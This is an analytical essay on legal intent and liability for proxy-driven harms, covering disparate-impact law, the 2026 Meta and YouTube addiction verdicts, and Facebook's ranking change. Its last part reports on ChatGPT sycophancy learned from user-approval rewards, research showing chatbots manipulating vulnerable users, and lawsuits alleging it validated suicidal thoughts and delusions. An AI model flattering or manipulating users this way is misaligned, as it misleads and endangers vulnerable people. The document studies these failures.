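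The leading definition of discriminatory intent comes from *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans absolute preference for civil service jobs. More than 98% of its veterans were men, so legislators must have foreseen that the rule would keep women out of the best posts. Helen Feeney had repeatedly lost jobs to veterans with lower examination scores. The Court upheld the rule, holding that a discriminatory purpose requires the state to have chosen its policy at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it. Henry Sidgwick counted every foreseen effect as intended, so he would have said the state intended this harm.

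The Court's definition covers a policy that the state "selected or reaffirmed", so it applies to keeping a proxy as well as to choosing one. A hospital that kept the cost score after 2019 would be discriminating intentionally in the *Feeney* sense if it did so because fewer Black patients got places, but not if it did so to save money, however well it knew the effect. The Court allowed that a very predictable effect can support an inference that somebody wanted it, but did not treat the inference as proof. Refusing a cheap correction would strengthen that inference considerably.

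Disparate-impact law considers more directly whether a correction existed. National Law Review's *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act* (2026) sets out the three steps of the federal housing department's 2013 rule. First, the challenger shows that a practice has a discriminatory effect. Second, the defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. Third, the challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that purpose. If a court applied those steps to the hospital score, the company might have met the second by pointing to the need to ration places. But once it had tested the new target itself, it would have great difficulty defeating the challenger's case at the third.

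### The federal retreat

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible". In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its investigators to close all pending disparate-impact charges (Hunton). In December, the Department of Justice removed the effects test from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programmes, and several other departments followed in 2026. In June, the Justice Department declared the commission's guidelines unconstitutional to the extent that they base liability on effects alone (Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*).

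The most important legal change for hospital scores came on 23 July 2026, when the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI for the programmes it funds. Only the government could enforce the Title VI disparate-impact rules, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) had barred private individuals from suing under them (National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026)). A Black patient passed over because of a cost-based score would now have to rely on another law, probably a state one. Title VII still contains a disparate-impact provision, and states can set their own rules, as Texas and Colorado have done with differing AI statutes.

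The Department of Justice (2025) defends the retreat partly by citing the wording of Title VI, which the Supreme Court reads as banning only intentional discrimination. It argues that an agency can't use regulations to forbid what the statute permits. It also argues that an institution can be liable for a disparity it doesn't know about. According to the department, this forces institutions to pay for investigations and then puts pressure on them to adjust their decisions by race, which the Constitution generally forbids.

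Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned a similar change at the Department of Education, AP reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). They argued that discrimination isn't always explicit and that courts have recognised the disparate impact standard for decades. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told AP that an unnecessary barrier has essentially the same impact as open exclusion. He expects schools to be more likely to keep harmful policies if they know that nobody will investigate.

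The argument from the wording of Title VI is about who may make the law, so someone could accept it and still want Congress to add an effects test. The argument about racial pressure is weaker for the hospital score than for some other policies, because the correction left race out of the model and changed only what the model predicted. A hospital could adopt the correction because it finds sicker patients. The larger number of Black patients would then be a foreseen effect rather than the aim, which is the distinction the Court drew in *Feeney*. Racial pressure is still a reasonable worry, because a hospital anxious about its statistics could add points to Black patients' scores and leave the bad target in place.

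The cost of investigating is a burden for a small clinic that buys its software, but much less of one for a manufacturer with millions of records. Requiring proof of intent also rewards that manufacturer for not investigating, as it would reward the feed's designer for keeping her dashboard simple. HHS will still treat statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, so a company that measures its results by race may be producing evidence against itself. Regulators can remove the incentive by making the measurement compulsory. New York has moved toward this for insurers' pricing and underwriting, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. In its guidance, the state tells insurers to assess AI systems for unfair discrimination before using them, and to look for a less biased alternative if they find a disproportionate effect.

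## The 2026 jury verdict on Instagram and YouTube

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, whose services Instagram and YouTube compete for people's time, had been negligent. The plaintiff, whom court papers call K.G.M., was a 20-year-old from Chico, California. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said that her addiction to them had contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, said she used Instagram for up to 16 hours a day, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026).

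The case was a *bellwether*, a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* reported about 1,600 such cases in California, plus more than 10,000 individual claims and about 800 from school districts nationwide. K.G.M. had also sued TikTok and Snap, but they settled before trial.

### What the features were for

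K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might stop. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer prevents it, and notifications bring back people who have left.

Arturo Béjar, who led engineering teams at Facebook until 2015 and later advised Instagram, told Scientific American that infinite scroll and autoplay were there to increase the time people spent, and that the company chose notifications by how often they brought people back. John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018) describes YouTube's public target, set in 2012, of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached four years later. In a separate case against Meta, a Nevada court wrote that the company's business model depends on maximising users' time so that it can collect their data and sell advertising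 (ruling reprinted in *Appendix to Petition*, 2026).

Béjar also recalled that Instagram used to tell people "you're all caught up" when they had seen every new post. The company later added suggested posts below the message, so people could keep scrolling. This weakened a stopping point Instagram already had, whereas the bedtime reminder that the feed's designer considered would have added one. Whether the change was wrong depends partly on why the company made it, since some users probably did want more to look at.

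The jurors saw internal Meta documents about young users, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These documents are good evidence that the company wanted children's attention and knew that some were below its age limit, but not that anyone wanted the children to become depressed.

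Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered by asking why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. YouTube had made much the same argument for watch time in 2012. K.G.M. testified that other users bullied her on the platforms, but that she went back because she found the bullying easier to bear than staying away (AP, 2026). A company that measured satisfaction by return visits would have counted her as a satisfied user.

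### Why the jurors had to set content aside

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects a publisher's choices about what to print. K.G.M. would almost certainly have lost if she had sued over particular photographs that made her feel ugly. Judge Carolyn Kuhl therefore let her sue only over the platforms' design, and repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

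Kuhl had explained the distinction before the trial, in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). Meta argued that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to other people's posts. Kuhl replied that a feature can itself cause harm even if the posts it leads to are also harmful. She added that even when the harm wouldn't have happened without somebody else's content, courts have refused to grant immunity on that basis alone.

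Suppose a girl scrolls through videos until three in the morning. She would lose the same amount of sleep whether they were about puppies or dieting. If she also starts skipping meals, dieting videos are a more likely cause than puppy videos. K.G.M. had also complained of harm that didn't depend on what she watched, testifying before the trial that TikTok's endless scroll interfered with her sleep.

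Recommendations are harder to classify than infinite scroll, because a ranking system affects users by choosing content for them. Meta asked Kuhl to rule that Section 230 barred any claim based on recommended content. She refused on procedural grounds, because California courts can't use a summary ruling to dispose of only part of a claim. The jurors then had to decide only whether the "design or operation" of each service was negligent, not which features were at fault. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that a ranking trained on engagement harmed K.G.M. Ten jurors may have agreed that Instagram's design was negligent while thinking mainly of its notifications or filters.

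Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that the line between content and design is "illusory", because gathering and arranging content is what publishers do. He expects plaintiffs to describe every complaint as one about design, which would leave Section 230 with almost no effect. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska compares the platforms to book printers, who are responsible for how a book is made but not for what it says. He thinks this comparison is too kind to the platforms, and suggests instead a slot machine that buzzes in its owner's pocket and spins again unless he opts out.

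Goldman is right that nobody would scroll for hours through blank pages. But that shows only that content was necessary for the harm, and a harm can have several necessary causes. His stronger objection is that a plaintiff could relabel her complaint about the videos as an injury caused by the "amplification feature" that chose them. A court could guard against this by asking whether the same harm would probably have followed if the videos had been about something else.

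In parallel federal lawsuits, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) ruled differently. It held that Section 230 protects the design and deployment of most of the features that the plaintiffs called unfair, but it allowed claims that the companies had failed to warn users about known risks of addiction.

On 9 June 2026, Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Both companies said they would appeal. Dickinson expects the appeal to turn on the law, because appeal courts usually defer to juries on the facts. If the California courts adopted the federal judge's view, the finding about design could be overturned,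 but the finding about warnings might survive.

### Whether the design did the harm

Meta mainly argued that K.G.M. had serious troubles before she used Instagram. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home. The company said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her troubles, and argued that she had turned to the apps to cope. However, one former therapist testified that social media could "make or break her mood".

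The jurors were instructed that Meta's negligence had to be a "substantial factor" in causing the plaintiff's harm, but not the only one. This was less favourable to the company than the test its spokesperson described, which was only whether her struggles would have existed without Instagram. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, compared the standard to a cupcake, which contains very little baking soda but wouldn't rise without it. A girl who was already unhappy could therefore recover damages if the app had made her worse.

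YouTube argued that it is a streaming service, more like television than social media, and lacks the features that make people seek approval on Instagram. Its lawyer, Luis Li, told the jury that K.G.M. had at first brought no claim against YouTube, and had said so under oath as an adult. He also said the company had set goals for respecting users' time and wellbeing, and that K.G.M.'s family hadn't used YouTube Kids or the other safety tools.

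The comparison with television is somewhat persuasive against a complaint about likes and comments, but less so against one about autoplay and personalised recommendations, since a television channel doesn't learn what keeps a particular child watching. The safety tools are a better argument, although tools that parents must find and switch on will do little for families who don't know there is a danger.

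Research outside the courtroom gives some support to the claim that these features drive compulsive use. *Digital Addiction* (Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, 2022) describes a randomised experiment in which some people could set limits on their future screen time. Those people used their phones substantially less, and the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a browser extension, Purpose Mode, that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. Scientific American reported that participants in their small study spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites, and that some liked the sites better.

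It is harder to show that the same features cause mental illness. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues report an experiment from the 2020 American election. They replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly in three months. The study didn't measure depression, and its subjects were adults, but it shows that a ranking can have a large effect on the proxy without a measurable effect on the outcome that critics fear. K.G.M.'s jury had to decide what had probably happened to one child, whereas the experiment estimated average effects.

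### What the jury found

K.G.M.'s remaining claims were for negligence and negligent failure to warn. Neither the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) nor its counterpart for Google, *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), contains a question about a defective product. Press accounts disagree about what kind of verdict this was, and the court's documents don't support Michigan Public's description of it as the first time a jury had found that social media apps should count as defective products. The difference matters because a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product however careful it was, whereas K.G.M. had to show that the companies had been careless.

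The jurors answered yes to all seven questions on each form. They then turned to damages and to whether the companies' conduct deserved punishment. The three kinds of finding required different things of the companies' state of mind:

| Finding against each company | State of mind K.G.M. had to prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence in the design or operation of the service | None |
| Failure to warn adequately | The company knew, or should have known, that the service was dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it |
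| Malice, oppression or fraud | For malice, an intention to injure or a conscious disregard of other people's safety |

The jury voted 10 to 2 on negligence, foreseeability and harm, and 9 to 3 on the damages and their division, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026). Nine votes were enough for a verdict. The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta owes $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube owes $900,000.

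The 70% figure compares Meta's responsibility with YouTube's. Jurors could assign responsibility only to those two defendants, and the shares had to add up to 100%, so they could not give a share to TikTok, Snap or anyone at home. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Instagram caused 70% of K.G.M.'s illness.

The warning claim needed its own evidence of cause, because a warning can prevent harm only if someone reads it. K.G.M. hadn't read Instagram's terms of service. An expert for her side said that a useful warning would have been large and prominent. Her mother testified that she learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after K.G.M. had started using the apps, and that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known. A warning would have given the family some of the company's knowledge without changing the engagement target.

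CBS News reported that the jurors found the companies "were aware" of possible harm to minors. On the warning claim, the jurors had to find only that each company knew or *should have known*, so a yes doesn't show which. Meta might have lost on that question even if every engineer at Instagram had believed the app was safe. Béjar's account of the company would be enough to establish this kind of fault. He said the features had no meaningful safety review and nobody asked what harm was intrinsic to them.

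### Malice without a wish to harm

Awareness became essential when the jury considered punitive damages. The Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* says that jurors found "malice, oppression, and fraud". But the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* has "malice, oppression, *or* fraud", as does the state's model form, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-3900. Punitive Damages* (2025). Jurors needed to find only one of the three to answer yes, and they didn't record which.

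"Malice" has a wider meaning in section 3294 of California's Civil Code than in ordinary speech. It includes conduct that the defendant intends to cause injury, but also "despicable conduct" that the defendant carries on with a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. The plaintiff must prove either by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for negligence.

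Conscious disregard is close to recklessness, though somewhat more demanding. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a case about a drunk driver who had no wish to hit anybody, the California Supreme Court required that the defendant knew the *probable* dangerous consequences of his conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. Two years later, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, an appeal court upheld punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, even though Ford had not wanted fires. The court found evidence that managers had learned from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and had put off fixing it to save money.

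For a company, the statute also requires that an officer, director or managing agent had the guilty state of mind or approved the conduct. A plaintiff therefore can't prove malice by combining what several employees each knew, and must show that someone senior knew. This is one reason Lanier spent so much effort on executives' documents. It is also why Béjar's evidence would both help and hurt the plaintiff's case. If nobody asked about harm, the company was careless, but it is harder to say that its leaders consciously disregarded the harm.

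After the trial, YouTube's lawyers argued that no evidence showed the company "actually believed its service was harming youth" and disregarded that belief, according to City News Service's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). This was a better argument than saying that YouTube meant no harm, which would have answered only half of the legal definition.

Kuhl rejected it. For Meta, she found substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users", the second kind of malice. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes her words. The passage it quotes about Google is milder, referring to evidence that YouTube put its profits before "the safety concerns of its minor users". A company can do that without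 believing that harm is probable, so on these passages alone, the punitive award against YouTube looks less secure than the one against Meta.

Half of the $6 million thus required no proof of the companies' state of mind, at least for negligent design. The other half required proof of a guilty state of mind, but conscious disregard was enough. The verdict doesn't show whether any jurors believed that the companies set out to injure children.

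### "Deliberately designed"

Lawyers for the plaintiffs have said from the start that the companies "deliberately designed" addictive platforms. A federal judge used the phrase when summarising the school districts' case (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Michigan Public reported the Los Angeles verdict as a finding that the companies had deliberately built their apps to be addictive.

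No one seriously doubted that engineers chose infinite scroll on purpose, and Béjar says they chose it to increase time spent. Saying they wanted compulsive use goes further, and saying they wanted the depression that might follow goes further still. K.G.M. didn't have to prove either claim. She had to prove that a reasonably careful company would have designed or run the service differently, and that this would have made a difference to her.

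Kuhl described the evidence more carefully than the slogan does. She wrote that YouTube used features that "would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". She was describing what the design does when it works, without addressing whether anyone had addiction as a goal. In the terms used for the feed, she was claiming that the design reliably produces the harm. The punitive award adds a finding that somebody senior knowingly accepted the danger.

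A jury may still respond to the stronger claim that the companies intended the harm. Lanier opened his closing argument with a picture of a lion and a herd of gazelles, and said that lions go for the weakest. The comparison suggests intent, because a lion means to catch the gazelle. After the verdict, one juror said, "We wanted them to feel it", which sounds more like anger at a wrongdoer than a calculation of reasonable care. If Knobe is right that people more readily call a harm intentional when they disapprove of it, some jurors may have come to believe the harm was intended, though they did not have to decide that.

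### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

The K.G.M. case covered several features over many years. Facebook's January 2018 change to its news feed is a simpler example of what a company learned after choosing a proxy, because it concerned a single ranking formula. Facebook announced that the feed would prioritise "meaningful social interactions" between people. Zuckerberg said he expected users to spend less time on the site as a result, and that the time they did spend would be more valuable. The company also had a commercial worry, since people had been commenting and sharing less.

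Meaningful interaction is hard to measure, so the engineers assigned points to different kinds of interaction. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (2021) described the system in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents. A like was worth one point, a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment up to 30. The feed favoured posts that it predicted would score highly. A long, kind message from an old friend and a furious argument under a post about immigration would both earn high scores.

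Facebook's own researchers soon reported that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people, and that false and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. Some European parties told the company that they had shifted towards more negative messages because of the change. This was partly a causal Goodhart failure, since provoking comments doesn't make them meaningful, and partly an adversarial one, since outsiders had learned what kinds of posts scored well.

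As a remedy, the staff proposed removing the extra weight that the formula gave to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. According to an internal account of a meeting in April 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other subjects if that meant a material loss in the score for meaningful social interactions. Facebook told the Journal that any algorithm can promote some objectionable material, that the change to its formula was not the source of the world's divisions, and that it had acted on its researchers' findings.

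This record contains no evidence that Facebook wanted angrier users in 2018, and Zuckerberg's readiness to lose some viewing time is evidence of good faith. By 2020, the company knew roughly what harm the formula was doing and how much a remedy would lower the score. The score was meant to represent healthier contact between people, so a fall in it was a reason to reject the remedy only if the score still tracked that goal, and the researchers had given the company good reason to doubt that it did. The documents are weaker evidence of how much the anger hurt individual users, which neither Facebook's staff nor the Journal measured nearly as precisely as the hospital study measured its outcomes.

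Massachusetts makes a similar allegation about teenagers in its own suit against Meta. The state says that Meta's staff recommended design changes to reduce young users' overuse, and that Meta pretended to have made them while continuing to profit from the old design. If the state can prove this, Meta will find it hard to call the overuse an accident.

### The New Mexico verdict

On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The New Mexico case had a different legal basis, though news reports often pair the two. The state sued under its Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, and the jury found that Meta had deceived consumers about how safe its platforms were for children, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026). Much of the case concerned adults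 who used Facebook and Instagram to sexually exploit children.

The money in the New Mexico case is civil penalties, which go to the state. That partly explains why the sum is more than 60 times K.G.M.'s award, which compensated one person and punished the companies for their treatment of her. The larger sum doesn't mean the New Mexico jury judged Meta's design to be worse.

A guilty state of mind matters more under New Mexico's statute than in ordinary negligence, but it concerns the defendant's statements. The statute covers false or misleading statements "knowingly made" in the course of trade, and provides for civil penalties where the violation is wilful. The state therefore had to show what Meta knew about its own statements, but not that Meta wanted any child to come to harm, or even that it had been careless in designing Instagram.

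This means a company's public assurances carry a risk that silence does not. Suppose the feed's designer reads that the new ranking keeps children awake, and a month later tells parents that her company puts children's sleep first. In a dispute about her motives, she might cite that statement as evidence that she meant well, but under a law like New Mexico's, the statement itself could be the offence.

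Meta said it would appeal against this verdict too. The jury decided only the first part of the case. In the second part, due to begin in May, a judge was to consider whether Meta had created a public nuisance. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, planned to ask the judge to order the company to change its apps. In Los Angeles, the next trial was due to start on 27 July.

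## ChatGPT, user approval and the wrongful-death suits

Engineers who train a chatbot want it to help people. They can't easily measure how much it helps, but they can count how many users liked an answer, so they use approval as a proxy. People usually like an answer because it helped them, but they also like hearing that they are right, and a chatbot that learns from their approval can learn to tell them so. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as seeking approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge the answers, instead of improving the answers.

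### From rating to reward to behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that can already continue a text and train it to imitate good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Engineers decide how much each signal counts.

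Suppose a man asks whether to leave his job and sell a gadget that, by his own figures, loses money on every sale. One answer points out the loss, and another praises his courage. The candid answer scores 8 on a general quality signal and 5 on a signal based on users' ratings, while the flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up 10% of the reward and quality the rest, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If ratings make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever ratings make up more than a third of the reward.

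The engineers in this example only changed a weight, perhaps for the good reason that users' ratings often reveal mistakes. Nobody told the model to flatter anyone. But training repeats the comparison over many prompts, and the model learns a general habit of flattery. It may then praise a bad diet or agree with an unfounded suspicion about the neighbours.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival developer, had already found the preference behind this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reported that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched their own views. Both people and the reward models that imitate them sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

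### The update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

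OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with other users', people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said it felt slightly off and were concerned about a change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while".

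OpenAI had good test results for the update, but a few experts were uneasy about it. The company released it because users in the test had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was very unlikely to catch the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the product, so it mostly used one measure of approval to check another. The makers of the hospital risk score would have had the same difficulty if they had checked their cost predictions only against actual costs. The expert testers judged something closer to the true goal, but they could report only an impression.

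By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure, but it is still a proxy, because a lonely man might be satisfied for years with a chatbot that agrees with everything he says.

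The quick withdrawal is good evidence that nobody at OpenAI wanted this behaviour, and the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it. The release still looks careless, because staff knew the general risk, expert testers had noticed a change they couldn't explain, and waiting a few days to investigate would have done the company little harm. It would have been reckless if the people who approved the launch had connected the testers' unease with sycophancy and gone ahead anyway, but OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that they did.

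### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, chatbots affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

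That last result matters most for a designer because it means users' ratings can rise while the advice gets worse. But the experiments were about ordinary quarrels and don't show that sycophancy causes delusions or suicide.

Agreeing with the user is not always harmful. *SycEval* (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models changed their answers to mathematical or medical questions when the user objected. The models did so in about 58% of cases. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of all cases the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

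The evidence on delusions is more theoretical. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Kartik Chandra and colleagues modelled a perfectly rational user who treats a chatbot's replies as evidence. If the chatbot chooses what to tell him based on what he already believes, he can become confident of something false. This risk remained in simulations where the chatbot could say only true things, and in those where the user knew it might be sycophantic. If real users behave similarly, a warning label would not be enough to remove the risk.

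Before April 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. An average over all users would barely show this manipulation, so a careful designer who read the paper would have looked separately at the people most likely to be hurt.

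### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and encouraged him to act on them. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it can't have contributed. The Raines' case is about GPT-4o as it had run since its release in May 2024.

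The Raines make several claims about what OpenAI knew. They allege that executives cut the safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week, over the objections of safety staff, to launch ahead of Google. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

In October 2025 the plaintiffs also alleged that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide. They say OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse such conversations until May 2024, then required it to continue them. Their lawyers said this changed the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct.

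If the Raines are right about the rules, somebody at OpenAI changed them on purpose, but that doesn't establish that anyone meant to harm users. A company might tell a chatbot to keep talking to increase use of its product, or because abruptly ending a conversation with a desperate person could make things worse. The plaintiffs want internal documents because the staff's reasons at the time would help to distinguish these explanations.

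Some evidence from outside the case supports the claim about testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff felt pressure to finish the tests of GPT-4o in a week, and an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners". But those tests concerned catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so spending more time on them might not have revealed how the model would respond to a lonely teenager.

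OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it said that Adam's injuries, to the extent they could be attributed to any cause, resulted from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that Adam had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

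"Unforeseeable" is the hardest word in that list to defend. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it tests its models on questions about suicide before release, so it expected some users to raise the subject. It also said it had only recently recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. That could explain why it gave the problem too little attention, but not why it would have failed to foresee it.

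OpenAI's argument about causation is stronger. The Raines must show that ChatGPT made a real difference to a boy who was already in danger, and nobody can tell from a transcript what he would have done without it. California law doesn't require ChatGPT to have been the only cause, and jurors in K.G.M.'s case against Instagram and YouTube heard the same rule. ChatGPT's referrals to outside help support OpenAI, but how much depends on the rest of the conversation, because advice to call a helpline does less good if the chatbot keeps agreeing that nobody else understands.

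### The coordinated cases

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge brought twelve cases together, including the Raines', as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* and halted most proceedings until the cases had a trial judge. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported bringing the cases together and the Raines opposed it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers' request for coordination described eight of the suits: five concern deaths and two concern minors.

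The lawyers allege that ChatGPT was "designed to and did foster harmful psychological dependency". They blame a memory that stores intimate details, human mannerisms, prompts to keep talking, constant availability and "heightened sycophancy". "Designed to" is again ambiguous. OpenAI certainly designed the memory, but the sycophancy seems to have come from training. If OpenAI later knew about the sycophancy and left it in place, then OpenAI accepted it.

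Four of the suits also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. In a civil suit, proof that a company broke a safety law can help to prove negligence. Deliberate action will be hard to prove, because no employee wrote the messages and probably none knew the people who received them. The plaintiffs would have to persuade a court to treat the chatbot's words as the company's own, or to treat the chatbot's design as the deliberate act.

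Another dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reported that OpenAI has called it a "software based service". If courts accept this, the plaintiffs could lose the claims that depend on a defective product, some of which require no proof of carelessness. They would still have their negligence claims, and the argument would return to what OpenAI should have foreseen. An earlier case against Character Technologies, another chatbot company, doesn't resolve the question because the parties settled before any ruling on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

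### One design and two victims

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. Both allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because the mother's was already under way. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, Legal Newsline reported. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's death that way. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault for either death.

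The difference could matter a good deal at trial. OpenAI can argue that Soelberg misused ChatGPT or ignored its terms, but it can't easily say this about his mother, who is in the case only because of what he did to her. But her death may also have been harder to foresee. A designer who knows that a chatbot validates paranoid beliefs can expect some users to become more frightened, but may not expect them to attack somebody else.

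### The suits of October 2026

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own court. Bernard and Hendrix noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the complaints share long identical passages and that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They are suing mainly under consumer protection laws and accuse the company of a "reckless pursuit of profit", in the words of *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (Associated Press, 2026).

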